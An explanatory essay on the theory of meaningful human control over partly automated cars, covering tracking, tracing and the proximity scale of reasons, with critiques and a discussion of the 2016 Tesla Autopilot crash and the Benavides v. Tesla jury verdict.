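# Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness in dual-mode vehicles

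## What it means for a person to control a car that can drive itself

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that do part of their work without a person directing them. A machine meets it when people keep the kind of control that leaves them responsible for what the machine does. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) ask when a car that either a driver or software can drive meets this standard. They answer that the car, together with the people and institutions around it, has to respond to the right reasons of the right people. An earlier theory had set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mainly develop tracking, because they thought earlier work on cars had already shown the importance of tracing.

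### Dual-mode vehicles and the duty to watch

A dual-mode vehicle, as the paper uses the term, is a car that its driver or its automation can drive, with control passing between them. The authors' example is a Tesla with the Autopilot feature. (Engineers use the term differently. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind the industry's standard applies it to a still hypothetical private car that could make any trip empty or with a person at the wheel.)

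Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the scale used by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from 0 for no driving automation to 5 for full automation. Fernández Llorca (2021) explains in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* that Level 2 automation handles both steering and speed within limited conditions, while the driver does the rest of the driving and supervises. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarizes this level for the public as "You Drive, You Monitor".

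Drivers must still monitor the car after several generations of software. Tesla's current Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can change lanes and make turns, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that its driver must still watch the road. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) still classifies it as Level 2.

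People do not monitor automated driving reliably. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, covers two crashes from 2024 in which Fords in a hands-free Level 2 mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour, killing three people in total. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact in either crash. The investigators found that one driver had relied too much on the automation and that the other, who was also impaired and speeding, probably had too.

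SAE International's standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, so a driver who stops monitoring still has the role of driver. But this doesn't settle whether it is fair to blame that person. When an automated system causes harm and nobody can fairly bear the responsibility, there is a responsibility gap, an idea that goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Naming a responsible person in the rules doesn't necessarily close the gap. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) warn that holding people legally responsible for things they did not control in the relevant way may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

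The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments wanted humans, not computers, to stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. But nobody had a detailed theory of this principle. Human presence alone was not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls almost nothing.

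### Michon's three levels of driving

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from an existing notion of control in traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three levels of tasks, from highest to lowest. Strategical planning is choosing where to go and by which route. Tactical manoeuvring deals with immediate traffic situations, such as turning at a junction or accepting a gap between cars. Operational control is the steering, braking and accelerating that make up a manoeuvre. Higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones.

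Michon was modelling what drivers do, and the two authors concede that it is unclear how far his three tasks add up to a general notion of control, but they use the tasks to build one. In their paraphrase, an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that the vehicle responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and loses control once it responds to none of these. This suits partial automation quite well, because the software takes over the operational and tactical levels and the driver keeps the strategical one.

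They first object that the notion demands too little. Someone who has picked a destination but doesn't understand how the car gets there still counts as in control, because the car is carrying out the plan. They say such a person holds "very loose reins". They see this as a safety problem, since the car can do something the person would not have chosen while everyone still believes a human is in charge. More automation makes this worse. Fernández Llorca points out that SAE's levels cover only the operational and tactical tasks, and the user still chooses the destination even at Level 5. On this notion, a passenger asleep in a fully automated car would therefore be in control of it as long as it was heading to the chosen destination.

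They also object that this notion of operational control treats human and artificial controllers alike. If it is just a match between a controller's operations and the car's behaviour, software can have it in the same sense as a driver. That may be convenient for an engineer modelling a handover, but it hides the difference that matters most when deciding who should answer for a crash, which is that only humans can bear moral or legal responsibility. Both objections show that Michon's levels can't settle questions of responsibility, which he didn't design them to do, but not that he described driving wrongly.

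### Guidance control

Philosophers of free will had long worked on the related problem of what kind of control responsibility requires. A person acting under a phobia or a powerful drug causes their own behaviour, yet there are good grounds for excusing them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential answer in 1998, which they called guidance control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on it.

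Guidance control has two requirements, both concerning the mechanism that leads to an action, which is roughly the process by which the person comes to decide. One is that the mechanism must be moderately reason-responsive. This means that, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it can recognise strong reasons to act or hold back and bring the person to behave accordingly. If an agoraphobic sees somebody in the street who needs help and agrees that they ought to go out, but cannot do it, their mechanism recognises the reason but fails to respond to it. Considering other circumstances is a way to test the mechanism the person actually has, and doesn't imply that the person could have brought those circumstances about.

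The mechanism must also be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them morally for those effects, and they must base both beliefs on appropriate evidence. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. Someone acting under brainwashing or subliminal persuasion does not meet this requirement, even if their behaviour responds fully to reasons, because the reasons are someone else's.

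Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think a person can be responsible for an action even if prior causes fully explain it. Their theory can be extended to machines because it makes responsibility depend on having the right sort of decision-making mechanism, which leaves open whether a mechanism that includes a machine qualifies. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might be enough to end it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and rework reason-responsiveness into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

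### Tracking

For tracking they add an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone is watching Federer close in on victory over Nadal in a Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off the television. In fact rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer then wins the real match as well. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires more than a true belief. Where P is the proposition and S the person, two subjunctive conditionals must hold:

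- If P were not the case, S would not believe P.
- If P were the case, S would believe P.

Tracking applies this kind of test to a system. It requires the system to register changes in the morally relevant facts and to adjust its behaviour when the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it change. For example, if children were present at a military target, the system would have to detect them, and if their presence changed the commander's reasons, its behaviour would have to change too.

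A system can perform well and still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures it had learned from. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Its record of correct answers could not reveal this, so one has to ask what it would do if the backgrounds were swapped.

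According to the NTSB, the camera system that Ford used to monitor drivers' attention did not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object held in the same line of sight, such as a phone. The system tracked the direction of the driver's gaze, which usually but not always indicates attention.

The 2018 version of the tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the effects. How reliable the response must be depends on the purpose, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold. They also leave open which people's reasons count, so a system may sometimes ignore its operator and still satisfy the condition by responding to the reasons of its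 designers or of legislators. Control in this sense keeps someone answerable, but it does not require the reasons to be good. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable.

### Tracing

The standard example for the second condition is a drunk driver, who may be too incapacitated at the moment of the crash to meet any test of responsibility. But the driver chose to drink, knowing that they would drive and might cause a serious accident, and their responsibility traces back to that choice. Tracing can also show that a driver is not responsible, for instance if someone else had tampered with the brakes.

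When a system is automated, responsibility for what it does usually traces back to several people. A pilot, for example, should check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do in an emergency. But the pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and the designers have a duty not to make it unduly difficult. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

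Meaningful human control requires that the same person understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. If programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no one meets both conditions and a responsibility gap opens. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the equivalent for cars. A manufacturer knows the limits of its system, and perhaps those of human attention, and passes responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. The driver accepts the terms but badly overrates the car or their own ability to take over in time. Tesla's advertising suggests that this is still a concern. Osmonbekov describes a company video of a 93-year-old who uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for road trips and errands, while Tesla cautions in its own guidance that none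 of the software's features can replace an attentive person at the wheel.

The definition of tracing can be read loosely or strictly. On a loose reading, a driver with an unread manual in the glovebox is arguably "in a position to understand" the car's limits, which would make tracing very easy to satisfy. But when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss commanders, they say that control may fail if the commanders lack the training or experience to actually perceive the system's actions as their own. This stricter reading is the one that creates a problem for Level 2 cars. Later summaries can omit it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, describes tracing simply as the possibility of tracing responsibility to at least one human.

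### Why the system includes the road

Both conditions apply to a "driving system" that includes the driver, the vehicle, the traffic environment, and the social, legal and political institutions around them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that roads and traffic norms belong in a theory about human reasons because they reflect the intentions of designers, policy-makers or a whole society. On their view, a car that stops at a red light is responding to those people through the light, which has no reasons of its own.

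The wide definition also changes what counts as a repair. If an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, its makers can improve its software, or a road authority can give it a separate lane so that the two never meet. Either measure can bring the system's behaviour into line with the reasons people have for protecting cyclists. Institutions can also improve tracing, for example through new training and licensing for drivers who must supervise automation. Because drivers are part of the system, a system that relies on more attention than people can sustain is defective, even if the manual tells them to stay attentive.

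Less human driving need not mean less human control, because a car can respond to the reasons of designers and lawmakers as well as those of whoever sits in it. The authors admit that this notion of control is more demanding than the usual engineering one, because more people's reasons now create design requirements.

Perhaps for that reason, the 2020 paper treats tracking and tracing, which were necessary conditions in 2018, as criteria that a system meets to some extent. It calls this shift "subtle but substantial". Real traffic would probably fail a strict condition, since no road network responds to every relevant reason all the time. A criterion lets an engineer compare two imperfect designs and work towards the better one. But the change removes a clear threshold, because the paper does not specify how much tracking is enough for a driver, or anyone else, to be fairly held responsible.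 Even a comparison requires some way of telling which people's reasons, and which of those reasons, a design should respond to and how they relate to one another. For this the paper proposes a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does.

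## The scale of reasons and the rule for choosing between them

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take their scale from the philosophy of action, which studies how people's reasons explain what they do. They begin with the three kinds of intention that Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished in her 1957 book *Intention*. When someone opens a door intentionally, the intention coincides with the act. When someone enters an apartment with the intention of stealing, the intention concerns a further act. When someone intends to go to the movies tonight but has done nothing about it yet, the intention comes before any action. Intentions can therefore be closer to behaviour or further from it. Anscombe also thought that people cite intentions mainly to make sense of an action, not to identify its physical cause. This view is useful for machines because a person's reasons can make sense of what a car does even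 if that person never touched the controls.

In the 1980s Michael Bratman extended this work to plans. Alfred Mele, summarising Bratman in 1992, called an intention for the present proximal and an intention for a later time distal. Distal intentions usually belong to larger plans, which help people coordinate their activities over time and with each other. Someone with a plan tends not to reconsider it, looks for ways to carry it out, and avoids intentions inconsistent with it. Joseph Raz had argued in 1975 that rules and norms can be reasons for action too, because they also coordinate and structure more immediate intentions.

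One piece of behaviour can have explanations at all these distances. If a car steers right, that may be because the driver wants to leave the highway, to go home, to get an early night or to do well at work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio borrow Donald Davidson's name for this, the "accordion effect". Philosophers had used these nested explanations to understand what people do, and the two authors use them to relate people's reasons to the behaviour of a whole driving system. They match proximal intentions to Michon's operational level and distal ones to the strategical level. Norms and values lie beyond Michon's model, which deals with an individual driver. Applied to a car, the order from distal to proximal looks like this:

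| Kind of reason | Example | Michon's level | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm or value | Help the victims of a crash | None | Lawmakers, society |
| Plan | Get home safely | Strategical | Driver or other user |
| Intention for a manoeuvre | Turn right at the junction | Tactical | Driver |
| Immediate intention | Brake now | Operational | Driver |

The authors treat the scale as continuous, so one could divide it into more or fewer rows for a different purpose.

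### What proximity measures

A reason is more proximal if it is simpler and closer in time to the behaviour. A plan to drive home consists of smaller intentions, such as taking a certain road, which in turn consist of even smaller ones, such as braking, steering right at the crossroads and accelerating. Complex reasons affect what the car does only through simpler ones, but the person with the plan need not have the simpler intentions themselves. For example, a train passenger plans to reach a place by a certain time but has no intentions about the train's speed.

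Only the relative closeness of reasons to the behaviour counts. Suppose somebody on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, and each command takes about 14 minutes to arrive. Even the most proximal intention is then far from the behaviour in absolute terms, but the delay does not change which reasons are closer than others.

Time and simplicity don't always go together, although putting them on one scale assumes that they do. A duty to help crash victims is very general, but it applies immediately to a driver who is passing a wreck. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place this duty further out on the scale than the driver's plan to go home, and they seem to do so mainly because the duty is so general.

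Interviews with specialists partly support the scale. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts what automated vehicles should consider when planning a manoeuvre. Moral reasons came mostly from distant parties such as policymakers and the public, and tactical and operational reasons mostly from road users and occupants, as one would expect from the scale. However, designers were a source of reasons at every level, and the same reason could appear at more than one level. Saving time, for example, is a strategic reason in choosing a route and a tactical one in deciding whether to overtake. A designer may therefore have to place the same reason on the scale separately for each kind of decision.

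### Two rules and two drivers

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a highly automated car could satisfy the tracking criterion by following two rules:

1. The car responds to a proximal reason if, and only if, no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. The car responds to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

Rule 2 leaves the driver in detailed control most of the time. When there is no conflict, the car follows the driver's steering and pedal inputs and doesn't substitute its own way of carrying out the plan.

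Two stories illustrate the rules. Lucy is driving home in dense fog on a winter night. She is a little technophobic and has chosen to steer by hand. Her intention to drive manually conflicts with no more distal reason, since no law in the story forbids it, so rule 1 allows it and rule 2 has the car obey her. Then she comes to a wreck that she hasn't seen. Her intention to keep going straight now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so rule 1 excludes it. The most proximal reason left is the plan, and the car acts on it by cutting the engine and swerving gently around the wreck. Lucy then decides to pull over and check the scene. This conflicts with nothing, so the car lets her. If a regulation had banned manual driving as unsafe, rule 1 would have excluded her choice to steer from the start.

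John reaches the same spot on his way home after working late, with the autopilot on. The car drives around the wreck and begins to pull over. John knows he has a duty to stop and help but doesn't want to, so he grabs the wheel and pushes the accelerator. His intention to drive on fits his plan to go home, but both conflict with the legal duty to help, which is more distal. Rule 1 excludes both, which leaves the duty as the only reason rule 2 can select. The steering wheel spins loosely, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls off the road with its hazard lights on. A voice tells John to put on his safety vest and offer help while the car sends an emergency call.

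Lucy's car overrides her for the sake of something she wants herself, while John's does so for the sake of other people and against everything he wants at that moment. On this account, John's car is still under human control, but the lawmakers' reasons prevail over his.

The paper presents the two rules as one example of a policy, not as the correct one. The example favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and the paper says that other algorithms could give more weight to some of the driver's proximal reasons. Nor is it "necessarily campaigning" for cars that enforce a duty to rescue. Its general claim is that a car under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of its driver and some of other people. It treats the choice of those reasons as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

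### Closeness and importance

The paper does not test its rules on harder cases, and the examples here are not taken from it. The main difficulty is that proximity measures how close and simple a reason is, not how much it matters. Suppose a rental company forbids its cars to leave the paved road, to protect the paintwork, and a driver steers for the grass verge to avoid an oncoming truck. If the company's norm is more distal than both the driver's intention and the plan to get home safely, rule 1 excludes both, and the car stays on the road. An unjust law could block a decent intention in the same way that the duty to rescue blocks John's selfish one.

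A defender could reply that a trivial or unjust norm is not a relevant reason and should be left off the scale. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say that deciding which reasons are relevant is a normative task. But then people make most of the moral judgments before they apply the two rules.

The reply also doesn't help when the norm is plainly relevant. Suryana and colleagues showed their experts a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbade overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. Under the two rules, the passenger's wish to overtake conflicts with the traffic law, so the car stays behind the cyclist as long as the lines continue. Only one expert said outright that the car should follow the cyclist, and that expert was the only one with a background in the legal side of automated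 vehicles. Several others thought it should overtake, citing traffic flow, safety and the discomfort of a cyclist with a car close behind. The interviewers had asked what would happen, not what should happen, so we have opinions only from the experts who volunteered them. These opinions are weak evidence about the right thing to do, but they suggest that many specialists would consider a fixed ranking of law over driver a mistake. Bratman's plans are also more flexible than such a ranking, since they resist revision only "to some extent".

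One alternative to a strict veto is to weigh reasons against each other. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) expresses people's reasons as mathematical functions and evaluates how well each path the car might take fits them. This can reveal a tension between, say, legality and comfort that a veto would hide.

But weighing has its own problem. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) objects to the proximity scale itself because there is often no common unit for comparing reasons. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal. Kozlovski argues that giving every reason a "proximity value" would mean manufacturing a unit that may not exist. The objection has less force against the two rules,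 which need only an order of closeness, than against anyone who treats closeness as a measure of weight or adds up scores for different reasons. One can see that a plan is more general than an intention to brake without measuring the importance of either. The objection also draws attention to ties. If making way for an ambulance requires a car to cross the line at a red light, two traffic laws conflict and neither seems more distal. Rule 1 then allows both, and rule 2 gives no way to choose between them.

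The rules also leave open whether a distal reason that is itself overruled can still block a proximal one. Suppose the wreck on John's road is a burning fuel tanker, and anyone who stops will probably die without saving anybody. Three reasons bear on what the car should do, from proximal to distal:

- John intends to drive on by turning left at the junction just ahead.
- The law requires drivers to stop and help.
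- Society wants to protect life, which is the more general value behind that law.

Rule 1 excludes turning left because it conflicts with the duty to stop, and excludes stopping because it conflicts with protecting life. Only protecting life remains, and it requires the car to get away but doesn't require a left turn. The car could therefore override John and turn right because of a duty that has itself been excluded. If overruled reasons can no longer exclude others, John's choice stands. Taken literally, though, rule 1 lets the car override him, since it applies to any conflict with a more distal reason. A designer could fix this by having the rule start at the distal end and discard overruled reasons as it goes, but that wouldn't solve the problems of trivial norms or ties.

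*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. It treats reasons as defaults that hold until another consideration defeats them, rather than placing them in a single ranking. For example, an agent that handles a researcher's mail may decline unsolicited press requests unless the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. A traffic law could work the same way, with exceptions for emergencies. Someone would still have to decide which considerations defeat which defaults, and Baum and colleagues expect people to keep revising those decisions as new cases come up.

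### Whether a car has to understand reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argued in 2019 that tracking requires the driving system as a whole to respond to reasons. This responsiveness may come from the people in the system or from choices that designers have built into the technology. They therefore reject, as a misreading of tracking, the objection that a car cannot follow these rules unless it recognises reasons and notices when they conflict. That ability seems to require an understanding of meaning, and machines that had it looked some way off at the time.

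The reply works well for Lucy. Her car needs no concept of a plan, because its designers can assume that nearly every driver wants to arrive safely and can program it to avoid obstacles. John's case is harder because, although the designers can decide in advance that cars should stop at accidents, something still has to distinguish a wreck with victims from an abandoned one on the night, or notice that an ambulance has already arrived. Designers can't anticipate every such conflict, and the car is overriding the driver, who could recognise one.

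The technical premise is also out of date. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models, which process images and text together, a version of the cyclist scenario with and without a written list of human reasons. The list significantly changed the models' decisions, bringing them closer to experts' recommendations, though the models were more sensitive to some considerations than to others. This doesn't show that the models understand the reasons, and the researchers warn that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact. But tracking requires only that behaviour vary with reasons in the right way.

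### Intentions and good reasons

So far "reason" has covered intentions, plans, norms and values. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that these are not, strictly speaking, reasons, and that designers need to know exactly what a car should track. The word "reason" can refer to either a motivating reason or a normative one. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. Veluwenkamp, following Davidson, takes it to be a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone.

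A person can have a motivating reason to do something without having a normative reason to do it. Alida believes it is going to rain and doesn't want to get wet, so she has a motivating reason to take an umbrella to work. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take one. This distinction is separate from the one between proximal and distal reasons, as Baum and colleagues also hold. A driver can be wrong about a proximal reason, such as whether steering right leads to the exit, or about a distal one, such as whether it will help their career.

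Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the theory draws on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. That account is meant to excuse people such as addicts whose desires are irresistible. But an addict acts on motivating reasons, namely a desire for a high and a belief that the drug will produce it. If responding to those were enough for control, the addict would be in control. The addict cannot respond to the good reasons to stop, such as a better life or keeping a job. So the responsiveness that matters for responsibility is to normative reasons, and a theory of machines that relies on this account for its plausibility should also use normative reasons. Veluwenkamp would keep the proximity scale but use it to order normative reasons from proximal to distal.

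Some philosophers think normative reasons depend on motivation. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so tracking people's actual intentions would still be a mistake.

The stories of Lucy and John fit this reading rather well. Lucy steers straight on because she thinks the road is clear, much as Alida takes the umbrella because she expects rain. The car saves Lucy by responding to the wreck. John recognises a normative reason to stop but isn't moved by it.

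The 2018 theory is harder to reconcile with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a controlled system to pursue "bad or wrong goals or values". In their example of a knowingly unlawful attack, they count the tracking condition as satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's wrong reasons. If tracking required a response to the normative reasons against the attack, the weapon would fail the condition, and the commander would have an excuse that nobody thinks they deserve. Yet the paper also treats the choice of relevant reasons as normative, so it gives some support to both readings.

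Guidance control suggests a way to combine them. It requires a capacity to respond to good reasons, and people who have that capacity are responsible even when they ignore such reasons. The addict lacks this capacity, while the commander has it and the weapon carries out the commander's decision. The argument from addiction therefore shows that something in the system must be able to recognise and act on normative reasons, but not that the machine must always put them ahead of its user's intentions. How much the machine has to do depends on how much the people around it can still do, so if the driver can't see the wreck, the car has to respond to it.

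A car that tracked only normative reasons might also interfere too much. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino so that he can gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse the trip. It does seem right for the car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. Veluwenkamp could answer that people's freedom to choose their destination is a normative reason. That would probably resolve the casino case, but designers would then have to decide how far this freedom extends, which raises the same disagreement about policy that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio left open. The normative reading also makes it harder to say whose reasons a car is tracking, since a fact such as a wreck in the road may be a reason for everyone.

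## Who is responsible when the car and the driver both fail

Lucy's and John's cars both detect the wreck and act in time, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also discuss a real crash in which neither the car nor its driver did. In 2016, a Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the road ahead. The car's sensors failed to recognise the lorry, the driver did not brake, and the collision killed him. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system had mistaken the large white lorry for part of the sky. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio report that Tesla defended itself by saying that the car had behaved as its limited capabilities allowed, and that the driver was not monitoring it properly despite several warnings to take the wheel.

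### What the driver understood

To satisfy tracing, the driver had to understand both the car and his own responsibility for it, and he may not have fully understood either. Perhaps nobody had trained him to supervise a partly automated car or to stay attentive while it drove. He may not have known how badly people perform in that role. The name "Autopilot", or inexperience, may also have weakened his sense that he was fully responsible for what the car did.

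If so, he was not fully morally responsible for the crash. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take this view from earlier work and say only that these facts "might indicate poor tracing". They have no evidence of what this driver knew. The warnings count against him to some extent, since they showed him that the car needed him. But a warning to hold the wheel doesn't show a driver what the car cannot detect, and someone who has ignored many such warnings without harm may come to treat them as routine.

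Even a driver who understands all this may be unable to act on it in time. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from automation. They conclude that the responsibility that manufacturers and the law assign to drivers may sometimes be unreasonable in practice.

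### What the car responded to

Whether the car satisfied tracking depends on which of the driver's reasons one considers. It responded well to his proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time and given him back control if he had turned the wheel. But a vintage car would pass that test too. The driver also wanted to arrive safely, and Tesla had not designed the car to detect that this plan now conflicted with his decision to leave the driving to Autopilot.

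Mecacci and Santoni de Sio identify two failures by the car. It did not detect the lorry, and before that it had not detected that the driver was in no state to intervene. It therefore did not use another way of keeping him safe, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane once he had ignored its warnings. Stopping there would not have required the car to detect a white lorry against a bright sky.

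They conclude that the design arguably left room for a responsibility gap, because the people who knew the car's limits were not the people who felt responsible for it. The design also left room for a control gap, because the driver had stopped carrying out his general intentions himself and the car could not always carry them out for him.

Closing this kind of control gap requires better automation, so more automation can mean more human control, provided it makes the car more responsive to the relevant human reasons. This argument applies only to tracking. A car that drives better may leave its driver with even less idea of when it will fail, which makes tracing worse unless someone else, such as the manufacturer, understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

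### Another meaning of "control gap"

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) use the term "control gap" for something else. They deny that responsibility gaps exist. Some harms, they argue, are nobody's fault, and designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine can be indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is risk, and that an autonomous machine has a control gap if it poses more risk than is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) restate the gap as a mismatch, in which an agent's actual causal control differs from the moral control that it ought to have or emulate.

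A control gap and an unacceptable risk can occur separately. Suppose a car almost never misses an obstacle, and its driver has stopped watching. When it does miss one, nobody is carrying out the driver's plan to arrive safely, so there is a control gap in the 2020 paper's sense, but the risk may still be low enough to be acceptable. Now suppose a car carries out its owner's plan to cross town as fast as possible and endangers pedestrians on the way. The risk is unacceptable, even though the car is doing what its owner wants. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could still criticise this car for ignoring the reasons of pedestrians and lawmakers, but they would call that poor tracking of other people's reasons.

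### Why the paper does not divide the blame

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say how to divide the blame for the 2016 crash between the driver and Tesla. They say they want design principles for greater safety and clearer responsibility, and they soon turn from the crash to dual-mode vehicles in general. Their theory also has no rule for converting a degree of tracking or tracing into a share of blame.

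Blame is also only one of the things that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps, which Calvert, Johnsen and George define as follows (the car examples are additions):

- **Culpability:** nobody can legitimately be blamed for the harm. This is the gap that the 2016 crash may have left.
- **Moral accountability:** people become less able to understand and explain to each other why they acted as they did. An engineer may be unable to tell a victim's family why the software ignored a lorry.
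- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision, such as its approval of a car whose software it can't interpret.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations. A driver who doesn't realise that supervising is a task has this problem well before any crash.

The 2021 paper criticises attempts to solve the problem with new technical or legal tools alone. For example, a court can order a company to pay without making future drivers more attentive.

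### A Florida jury divides responsibility

Courts have to decide how to divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla was ordered to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

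In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

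The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The camera and the braking address the two failures that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio found in the 2016 crash, where the car detected neither the driver's inattention nor the obstacle.

McGee's car detected some inattention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that ignoring the car's warnings led to a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the day of the crash. This history supports both parts of the verdict, because McGee had plenty of evidence that the car required attention, and Tesla's design let a driver who kept ignoring the warnings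 resume using Autopilot almost at once.

The law and the theory conflict more sharply over the accelerator. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, McGee was pressing the accelerator, and this overrode the car's safety features. One of Florida's tests for a defective product is whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The brief argues that no ordinary consumer in 2019 expected a car to take back control from someone who was steering and accelerating. Under the two example rules in the 2020 paper, the car should take back control, because pressing the accelerator conflicts with the driver's plan to arrive safely. The brief also warns that making cars brake for hazards outside the lane would make them brake for imaginary ones, and that the car behind might then hit them.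 A designer who follows the paper's rules has to deal with that risk.

Florida law also judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. According to the brief, the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash. If so, that helps Tesla in court, but it doesn't show that the car satisfied tracking. A whole generation of cars can respond poorly to their drivers' plans. That would be a reason to change the cars or restrict their use, even if no manufacturer was at fault.

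The jury's percentages also don't measure how much control each party had. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and Marquette University Law School points out that in most states a driver found mostly at fault would have collected nothing. A manufacturer can therefore owe a great deal when a bystander dies but nothing when the driver dies, even if the fault is divided the same way.

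### Whose reasons does the car follow?

A jury can identify the responsible parties from their legal duties and the cause of the harm. Many supporters of meaningful human control hope that tracking can also help identify them. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking can't do this if everyone has the same reasons.

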